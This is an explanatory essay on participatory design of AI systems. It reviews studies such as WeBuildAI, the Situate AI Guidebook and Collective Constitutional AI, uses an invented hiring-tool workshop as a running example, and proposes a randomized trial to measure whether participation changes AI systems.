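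Jobseekers' charities, unions and disability organisations could maintain a shared set of test job applications, including some from agency workers and people returning to work after years of caring for others. Any employer could test its hiring tool on these applications before using it. Local applicants and recruiters would then have the test results from the start and could spend their time discussing whether to use the tool.

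The journalism case comes closest to giving people a real say over the foundation, because the union, like the Māori speakers, would control something that developers want. The hiring test set would have less influence unless employers refused to buy models that failed it or a regulator required models to pass it.

Suresh and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their proposal. A powerful subfloor organisation could become as remote as the developers. Having several layers makes it easier for each party to blame another when something goes wrong, and people who already have little time would do much of the work. Companies could also use the subfloor for participation-washing on a larger scale.

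### Who can act on a finding?

Tools that guide participation may rest on the assumption that whoever finds a problem also has the authority to act on it. Richmond Wong, Michael Madaio and Nick Merrill make this criticism of AI ethics toolkits. For example, a form may have one box for a harm and the next for a mitigation, as though anyone who could think of a mitigation could also carry it out.

The group in the invented workshop made this mistake when it named the support worker as the owner of a plan to record who reads each application and to offer rejected applicants a second reading. The support worker doesn't manage the engineer who would have to change the software or the recruiters who would have to do the extra reading. On 26 February, the company could truthfully report that the harm has an owner and a mitigation, although nobody with the power to make the change has agreed to it.

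A better form could ask who must approve each measure, whether that person has agreed, and where participants can appeal if they refuse. These questions would at least make a refusal visible, but they can't give participants authority, and a manager who dislikes the answers can stop using the form.

This criticism is compatible with the experiments in which people found more problems when they used a checklist or personas. Those experiments measured how many problems people found, while Wong, Madaio and Merrill are concerned with what happens after problems are found. A longer list of harms may even weaken participants' position if the organisation treats completing the list as the end of its work.

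### Does the critique apply to employees?

Most of these critics have outside communities in mind, and employees are in a different position. The support worker is paid during the workshop, so the complaint about unpaid labour hardly applies. An employee also knows that the tool exists and can ask a colleague how it works. But the organisation asking for the employee's opinion also sets their pay and can dismiss them.

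*Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor, 2025) provides some evidence on how much a paid role protects people. It defines secondary stakeholders as people who influence AI systems without a direct contract with one. They include activists, people whose data trains a model, and the researchers and developers who organise participation. The hiring tool's current applicants would be primary stakeholders because it affects them directly, while past applicants whose records trained it would be secondary stakeholders.

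Ajmani and colleagues interviewed 12 people, three from each of four groups: researchers, developers, activists and data workers. They judged each person's position by whether that person had enough information, a real chance to agree or refuse, and some power to shape what happens. Each condition builds on the one before it.

Two of the paid workers differed in how much they knew about their work and whether they could refuse parts of it. Fiona (a pseudonym) moderated online content under a contract and didn't realise that her work was training an AI system. Her employer had warned her that the job might be slightly challenging, but she had to watch violent videos from the war in her home country, with no way to withdraw her consent. Falen used her clinical expertise to label therapy sessions for a mental health company. She knew what the labels were for, and could exchange a session for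 another if it was too distressing.

Both women had paid work, but only Falen could refuse a task and keep her job. This protected her, but it did not let her decide what the company built. An activist in the study suggested looking for coercion, where people give up power because they have no other choice. By that test, a recruiter who expects the ranking tool to replace her would find it hard to object to it in front of her manager, so her agreement is little evidence that she supports it.

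The organisers also lacked power. Practitioners could explain a study to its participants and ask for their consent, but had no workable way to do the same for the thousands of people whose writing was in a dataset. One practitioner wrote articles for the public about language models and felt the effort was rather hollow. These practitioners already cared about participation, and the study of them included no company lawyers or product managers, so its lessons apply to most non-technical staff only by analogy.

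Employees have an advantage over most outsiders because they can organise, as the Scandinavian workers did through their unions. The hiring company's recruiters could organise too, but the applicants don't share a workplace and usually don't know one another.

Delgado and colleagues found that teams often use stand-ins for the people affected, such as teachers who speak for children. One industry interviewee recruited colleagues who had similar upbringings to the intended users, but admitted that people who work at a technology company are "strange in different ways". A support worker, for example, can usefully report what applicants say on the phone, but can't accept a risk on their behalf.

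### Is two hours better than nothing?

Practitioners defend limited participation against the critics. One told Delgado and colleagues that by "participatory" they often meant two hours, and argued that this was better than no participation. Others pointed to deadlines, budgets and participants' other commitments.

This is persuasive as a claim about finding harms. The group found a fault in the ranking tool because of the agency worker's note about 11 employers in four years, and would have found it whether or not the worker had a vote. A company that waits to involve workers until it can set up a full partnership may release the tool with the fault still in it.

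Delgado and colleagues answer that some participation can be worse than none. It may take people's time and knowledge without giving them anything in return, strengthen those who already dominate a community, or weaken demand for better participation. The last danger seems the most serious in the hiring company's case. If a union asks for a seat on the committee that approves the tool, management can reply that it has already consulted jobseekers. A company can reduce this danger by stating in writing that the workshop gathered information and that nobody there approved the tool.

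Two applicants can't represent several thousand, but they can still contribute knowledge. One example can show that a person who has had many short jobs can be reliable. It can't show how many such people apply, which the engineer would have to look for in the data. It also can't show what other agency workers would accept in exchange for a quicker decision. A group's small size is therefore a much stronger objection to claims that it gave consent than to what it discovered.

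Organisers can also shift some power to participants if they use their position well. *From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) draws on interviews with 18 "participation brokers", who bring participants into machine-learning projects and turn their contributions into something developers can use. Some brokers worked with an existing organisation instead of assembling a new group, so that participants arrived with allies. Others taught people how models learn before asking them for data.

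Participants gained power most clearly at the testing stage. In some projects in the Global South where the data scientists were not local, participants tested the model's results themselves and decided whether it improved on the existing system and was ready for use. Participants seldom get to make such decisions about deployment. The hiring company could give them this power by agreeing in advance not to launch the tool until a panel of recruiters and former applicants has approved the test results.

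But brokers also kept a lot of power. They chose the participants and usually started the project. They or the data scientists set the categories that participants had to fit their experience into. Some showed people a working model at the start to make the discussion concrete, which helps newcomers but may close off the option of not using machine learning.

Most had also focused on intended users. One, who worked on medical software, said patients were nowhere near taking part in developing algorithms. Another questioned whether people who only consume a product need to be included.

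Cooper and Zafiroglu looked for projects that other researchers admired for their collaboration, so these are likely among the better cases. They didn't interview participants, who might have described the balance of power differently. The study shows that brokers can share important decisions, but gives no reason to think they usually do.

### Which decisions need an expert?

Some practitioners make the opposite objection, that participants may get too much say over matters they don't understand. One of Cooper and Zafiroglu's interviewees said that "innovation is not a consensus-building process". Several others saw little point in involving people in model development, which takes a lot of technical skill and which they thought mattered less than the data and the final test. Some of the people Delgado and colleagues interviewed said that participants don't know how the technology works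 and can't foresee the effects of design choices.

Many choices that look technical involve a question that no engineer is specially qualified to answer. Others do require technical knowledge. An applicant can't tell whether the engineer has split the data correctly for a test, and a vote would not help. Learning enough to judge such things takes time, and Birhane and colleagues warn that this burden can distort who takes part and why.

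Suppose 50 of 1,000 applicants are suitable. The tool shortlists 70 people, of whom 30 are suitable. The engineer calculates that doubling the shortlist to 140 would raise the number of suitable people on it to 40. At five minutes per application, the recruiters would spend almost six more hours reading, and ten more suitable people would have a chance of an interview.

An expert has to do the calculation, but once applicants and recruiters have the figures, they can discuss for themselves whether ten people's chances are worth six hours of work. Yet participants had input on matters such as decision thresholds in only eight of the 80 projects. It is often practical for the engineer to present two or three options with their consequences and leave participants free to propose another.

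Even so, a panel of applicants shouldn't decide every non-technical question. Birhane and colleagues argue that participation organised by a company can't replace democratic institutions and the law. If two applicants in a workshop agreed to a rule that discriminated against older people, the law would still rightly prohibit it.

### Facts and purposes

Evidence could resolve some of these disagreements. Delgado and colleagues cite earlier critics for the claim that weak participation crowds out stronger forms. Researchers could test this by comparing companies that held a one-off consultation with similar companies that did not, and recording which ones later gave outsiders a vote. A fairly small study could also test whether applicants can understand a shortlist threshold after a half-hour explanation. The proposal for intermediate layers needs a working example, since all three of Suresh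 and colleagues' cases are hypothetical.

Other disagreements would remain however much data there was, because people want different things from participation. Data & Society (2023) defines public participation as giving the people most likely to be affected influence over a system, including decision-making power. By that definition, a consultation that removed every fault from the hiring tool would still fall short. One of Groves and colleagues' interviewees thought engaging with people should be good for business because it leads to better products. By that standard, the same consultation would be a complete success. Delgado and colleagues instead ask each project to state in advance how much authority participants will have, so others can hold the project to what it stated.

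Researchers also disagree about whether taking part in design is the right kind of power to want. *The Right to AI* (2025) generally places users no higher than the informing or consultation rungs of Arnstein's ladder. *The urban right to AI* (2026) attributes part of the problem to surveys, one-off consultations and transparency reports that create no enforceable right to influence anything. *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* argues that people need room to challenge decisions, for instance through courts and ombudsmen, as well as to deliberate over them. For most applicants, a right to have the decision reviewed may matter more than the workshop, because only two of them can attend the workshop, while anyone the tool rejects could ask for a review.

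## Does participation change the AI system?

A workshop whose members have no vote can still change a system if the company acts on what they say. In the invented session, an applicant's note about 11 employers in four years led the engineer to promise a fix by 12 February. Several more steps are needed before agency workers get more interviews, and the harm can be overlooked at any of them.

1. **Recorded.** The facilitator writes down that the model treats short jobs as a weakness. If the note only mentions "bias", nobody will know what to change.
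2. **Accepted.** Someone with authority agrees that the problem deserves time. The head of recruitment might reply that people with short jobs really do leave sooner.
3. **Assigned.** A named person gets the task and the hours to do it.
4. **Implemented.** The engineer changes how the model counts jobs, and the change reaches the version that recruiters use.
5. **Checked in use.** A few months later, someone compares the ranks of agency workers with those of similar applicants. The model may have found another sign of agency work, such as gaps of a few days between jobs.

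Most studies measure only the first step. The experiments with AI LEGO, the brainstorming assistant and the sticky stories all counted what people wrote down. That count is a poor guide to the later steps, which have their own limits. If the engineer has time for three changes before launch, a workshop that finds 30 harms will lead to the same number of changes as one that finds 15. The longer list helps only if it leads the company to choose better changes.

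### What evaluations of Responsible AI tools measure

*A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (Berman, Goyal and Madaio, 2024) found the same gap in 37 publications about 27 tools, including fairness software, documentation forms and workshop guides. Most of the evaluations examined how easily people could use a tool (usability) rather than whether using it caused the result its designers wanted (effectiveness).

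Only four of the publications discussed effectiveness directly, and not all of them tested it. Two examined "initial effectiveness", one in a classroom and the other in a series of pilot workshops. The third asserted that a workshop guide was effective, and the fourth pointed out that user-focused measures miss part of what makes a project succeed.

Many evaluations had one person try a tool alone, often on a mock task with a public dataset. An engineer may find a fairness test easy to use under these conditions but then fail to persuade a manager to act on the result. Ease of use can even work against a tool's purpose, because designers often want the tool to fit into existing routines that may themselves need to change.

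Berman and colleagues chose the 27 tools for variety from 145 candidates, so four in 37 is not an estimate for the whole field. They read only public documents, and companies may have better evaluations that are unpublished. Their search ended in December 2022. Later experiments have made more careful comparisons, but studies that follow teams for months still appear to be rare. The closest example is the set of emails that Nahar and colleagues sent after two months, which only nine people answered.

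As one remedy, Berman and colleagues suggest that designers write out a "theory of change", a chain of if-statements that leads from using the tool to the result. For the invented workshop, the theory might be that if an applicant names a harm, if the head of recruitment accepts it, and if the engineer has time to fix it, then fewer suitable people will miss an interview. Researchers can then test each "if" separately.

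### WeBuildAI: participants as voters

The best-documented attempt to put participants' views directly into an algorithm took place at 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers drive surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations such as food pantries. Employees called dispatchers decided which organisation got each donation. They often chose for convenience, and 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations.

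In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) worked for a year with 23 staff, donors, volunteers and workers at recipient organisations. Each participant first answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two possible recipients should get a donation. A program used the answers to estimate how much weight that person gave to factors such as travel time, poverty and weeks since the last donation. The resulting personal model multiplied each factor by its weight and added these up to score each recipient. Participants could also write scoring rules by hand. Of the 15 who completed all the sessions, ten preferred the model learned from their answers and five preferred their own rules.

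When a donation comes in, every personal model ranks all the possible recipients, and the rankings count as votes under the Borda rule. With *m* recipients, the one in position *k* gets *m* − *k* points from each ranking. Suppose two models rank three recipients, one as A, B, C and the other as B, C, A. A gets 2 + 0 points, B gets 1 + 2, and C gets 0 + 1, so B wins.

The participants also decided how much each group's vote should count. On average, they gave the charity's staff 46% of the votes, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. Since three staff members and eight people from recipient organisations took part, one staff member's model counted about five times as much as one recipient's.

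The researchers then ran the algorithm on 1,760 donations from 2018 and compared its choices with those the dispatchers had made.

| Measure | Dispatchers | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Donations per recipient organisation (median) | 2 | 4 |
| Most donations to one organisation | 59 | 20 |
| Inequality between organisations (Gini index, 0 = equal, 100 = one gets everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Poverty rate in the recipient's area (median) | 18.3% | 21.6% |
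| Distance from donor to recipient (median) | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The algorithm did better on every measure, but this does not show that participation was the reason. The researchers compared it with the dispatchers and with random choice, not with an algorithm that engineers had written alone for the same goals. Random choice had a Gini index of 32, so even a method that uses nobody's opinion spread donations more evenly than the dispatchers did. Allocating food is also easier in a simulation, because in practice people sometimes don't answer the phone.

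Participants had no say over some earlier decisions. The charity already wanted an algorithm, partly to reduce the dispatchers' workload. The researchers chose the factors, but drew them from earlier interviews with the people involved. Nobody took part as a recipient of the food. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues explain that recipients usually don't know how the food reaches them and that the charity had no contact details for them, so workers at the recipient organisations represented them.

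The project also influenced the charity's staff. One of them had assumed that volunteers cared a great deal about travel time. After seeing the volunteers' models, she wondered whether she had been listening mainly to those who complained. But one volunteer trusted the charity less after she saw that its staff gave little weight to poverty, income and access to food.

#### What the charity uses now

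The *WeBuildAI* paper ends with a plan to deploy the algorithm. Some years later, dispatchers at 412 Food Rescue began using Suggested Nonprofits, a tool that ranks possible recipients for each donation. Food Rescue Hero's *Harnessing Data for Fairer Food Distribution* traces the tool to a partnership with Min Kyung Lee, WeBuildAI's lead author, and another researcher. The tool rules out organisations that are closed or can't take the food, then favours those that are nearby or have waited a long time. Dispatchers still make the decision, as nearly all the WeBuildAI participants had wanted.

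The published description of the tool doesn't mention personal models or votes. According to it, the tool doesn't use data on food insecurity because these are missing for some of the places where the platform operates. The two factors that move an organisation up the list are distance and time since the last donation, which the charity's staff had weighted most heavily. Gaps in the data may fully explain why the volunteer's priorities are absent, but in effect the staff's view prevailed.

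Ridge, in *People Over Algorithms*, reports that the number of donations going to the quarter of organisations with the fewest has doubled since the launch. This is the only result from actual use, and it is hard to interpret because an organisation that had an unusually bad year will probably do better the next, and the total amount of donated food may have grown. Comparing similar cities with and without the tool would help to separate these causes. A field study like this seems feasible, since *A Deployment Study of a Data-Driven Volunteer Engagement System for Food Security* covers a different algorithm at the same charity.

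In a later project there, requests led more directly to software. Raman, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *RescueLens*, interviewed three of the charity's organisers about the comments that volunteers leave after a trip. The organisers wanted a way to sort the comments, a list of donors and recipients that needed attention, and help correcting outdated directions. The researchers built a tool that uses a language model to provide all three, and the charity has used it since May 2025. But the organisers were its future users, and the researchers had raised the idea of an automatic tool in the interviews. Kallina and colleagues found that turning users' requests into features is what companies already do most. It is much less clear that people outside an organisation can get the same response.

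### The Situate AI Guidebook: questions before a project starts

WeBuildAI began after the charity had decided it wanted an algorithm. *The Situate AI Guidebook* (Kawakami, Coston and colleagues, 2024) addresses the earlier decision of whether a public agency should build a tool at all. Its example is Michigan's unemployment agency, which used a fraud-detection system for more than two years before realising that over 90% of the cases the system flagged were false, a problem that a better screen or a clearer warning label could hardly have fixed.

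Over eight months, the researchers worked with 32 people from four American public agencies and three community advocacy groups. The participants included agency leaders, AI developers, frontline workers and advocates, some of whom support parents in disputes with child welfare services. Some of the agencies had already abandoned an AI tool. The participants proposed and revised questions they thought an agency should discuss before approving a project.

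The result was 132 questions on four topics: the goals of the tool, its social and legal effects, the limits of its data and model, and the organisation's ability to manage it. Participants were especially drawn to questions that bring out disagreement, such as whether agency staff and affected families mean the same thing by a "fair" decision. Kawakami and colleagues note that toolkits written for industry focus less on community needs and the agency's own biases.

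In this case, participants changed the guidebook but did not decide on any AI project, and the guidebook gives advocates no power to stop one. The agencies planned to try it out. The project's web page, *Situate AI Guidebook*, offers version 1 as a work in progress and lists no pilot results, though agencies may have run pilots without publishing them. A record of even one proposal that an agency dropped or altered after using the guidebook's questions would be valuable.

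#### Why public bodies hesitate

Agencies may avoid such discussions for reasons that no set of questions can remove. For Connected by Data's *Demand and delivery of public engagement on data and AI* (2026), Judith Townend interviewed eight British civil servants and participation practitioners about central government, focusing on education and justice. They first completed a fictional story so that they could speak frankly without describing their own department.

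Most interviewees described a risk-averse culture in which officials fear what the press and public will do with information about unfinished work. Lack of money and time was another obstacle, and interviewees took the size of the budget as a sign of how much senior leaders cared. Support from senior people helps, as do colleagues who can explain what the department would gain. Interviewees also saw the government's push for AI as an opportunity, because well-planned engagement on AI could make engagement more acceptable across the civil service.

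Eight people who have worked on participation are too few to show how common these attitudes are, but their account fits the lack of published results. An official who worries about opening a project to the public has even more reason to worry about publishing a list of the public's objections and whether the department acted on each. Connected by Data recommends independent evaluations of engagement work, which would be more useful if they included such a list.

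### Collective Constitutional AI: from a public vote to a model

Anthropic's experiment used public input to shape the technology more directly than the guidebook did. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, turned the votes of about 1,000 American adults into a "constitution", a set of written principles that a language model uses in training to judge and improve its own answers. They trained a research model on this constitution and compared that model with one trained on Anthropic's own principles.

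About half of the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The model trained on the public's version showed less social bias in a standard test than the other model and did about as well on language and mathematics. This comparison is stronger than the one in WeBuildAI because the two models differed mainly in who supplied their principles. But it covers only one public constitution, and another group of 1,000 people might have produced a different one.

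The public's control ended with the votes. The researchers then merged similar statements and reworded them to suit the training method.

For its Claude 3 models, released in 2024, Anthropic added a principle from the public's constitution that encourages respect for people with disabilities. This is a rare case in which an idea from the public can be traced to a product with many users, though the company used only one principle and chose which one.

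In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its list of separate principles with a long document explaining how Claude should behave and why. The company sought comments on it from outside experts and earlier Claude models. No public record appears to link any passage to the 2023 vote. Some of the public's ideas may remain in different wording, since many were close to the company's own, but an outsider can't tell whether the vote affected the new text.

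### Four things to record

That question could have been answered with a fairly short record. Mushkani proposes that any account of a participatory AI project should state at least four things: which groups or organisations took part, at what stage, which decisions they influenced, and how their input became a decision. The company could fill these in for each request about the hiring tool. The table assumes that the head of recruitment has now answered the applicants.

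| What to record | Count consecutive agency jobs as one | Have a recruiter read every application |
|---|---|---|
| Stage | After the prototype, before the company decided how to use it | The same |
| Participants | Two recent applicants, a recruiter and a support worker; no jobseekers' organisation | The same |
| Decision influenced | How the model measures length of employment | None; the head of recruitment refused on 5 March |
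| Mechanism | The engineer agreed to the change during the workshop | The product manager passed on the request, and the head of recruitment was free to refuse it |

The second column of answers is less flattering to the company, but without it a reader would see one successful request and might assume the applicants got everything they wanted. The fourth row also shows that both outcomes depended on an employee's goodwill.

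Mushkani presents the four items as minimum documentation, not a certificate of quality. He would treat a record as insufficient if it claims participation but omits the stage, the mechanism or the influence on decisions. By this standard, the guidebook has a good record of how participants shaped its questions, but no record yet of those questions affecting an agency's decision.

The four items do not cover the last step, checking the change in use. The company could complete the table and then quietly undo the change in the next version of the model, so it should add a fifth row with a date and a result. The row might read, "On 12 August, 45 of 100 suitable agency workers reached the shortlist, up from 30 before the change. For other suitable applicants, the figure was 60." Readers would learn that the fix had helped but that agency workers were still at a disadvantage.

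### A better test

Even a good record of a single project can't show what would have happened without the participants. The engineer might have noticed the problem with short jobs a month later anyway. To find out, researchers would have to compare many teams, for example in a trial.

In the experiment, 192 product teams that are about to analyse the harms of an AI system are randomly assigned to three groups of 64. Each team holds a two-hour workshop with seven people, the same instructions and an equally clear description of its system. In the first group, all seven have technical training. In the second, two of the seats go to non-technical staff, and in the third, those two seats go to people whom the system affects. The last two groups are separate because a company might otherwise use good results from affected people to justify inviting its own non-technical staff, such as lawyers,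 instead.

Someone then has to rewrite the entries in a uniform style, because a phrase such as "they'll think I can't hold down a job" would reveal who was in the workshop. A panel rates the severity of every harm from 1 to 5 without knowing which workshop produced it. The panel should include affected people as well as specialists, since the two groups may disagree about severity.

After six months, an outside reviewer examines each system and counts the changes still in place that address a harm rated 4 or 5. The reviewer also sorts these changes by whether they affect the screen, the model, the rules for using it, or the decision to use it at all, because a simple total would count a new warning label the same as the withdrawal of a dangerous product.

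The number of teams the trial needs depends on the size of the effect it should be able to detect. Suppose all-technical teams make two such changes on average, with a standard deviation of two. To have an 80% chance of detecting one extra change per team, at the usual 5% significance threshold, the researchers would need about 64 teams per group. About 17 per group would be enough to detect two extra changes. With three teams per group, as in the chatbot comparison by Govers and colleagues, the difference would have to be about six changes, with teams that include participants averaging eight and the others two.

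Existing studies are much smaller and mostly end sooner:

| Study | Teams or organisations | Where the published evidence ends |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEGO | 6 teams | Problems written down |
| Brainstorming with an AI assistant | 10 teams in the evaluation | Risks and mitigations written down |
| Value Cards | 14 student groups | A recommendation in class |
| *What Could Go Wrong?* | 4 work teams | A discussion |
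| WeBuildAI | 1 charity | A simulation with past donations |
| Situate AI Guidebook | 4 agencies and 3 advocacy groups | A set of questions |
| Proposed trial | 192 teams | Changes still in place after six months |

Few companies have 192 suitable teams, so several would have to cooperate, or a government could run the trial across its departments. Teams in the same department talk to each other, and an engineer might tell a colleague in another group what an applicant said. Assigning whole departments would reduce this problem but require more teams, because teams in one department tend to behave alike. With four teams per department and a correlation of 0.1 between those teams, the number needed rises by 30%, to about 84 per group. A trial with 17 teams per group would be a sensible first step and could at least reveal a large effect.

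Teams that know their changes will be counted may make a few easy ones for show. Ignoring changes that address only minor harms reduces this problem but can't prevent it. A tool may also seem to work because management already supports it, as Berman and colleagues warn, so the researchers should record such support for every team.

Berman and colleagues also suggest that the people affected should help decide what counts as success. Job applicants might care less about the number of changes to the model than about how many rejected people got a second reading, and how many of those then got an interview.
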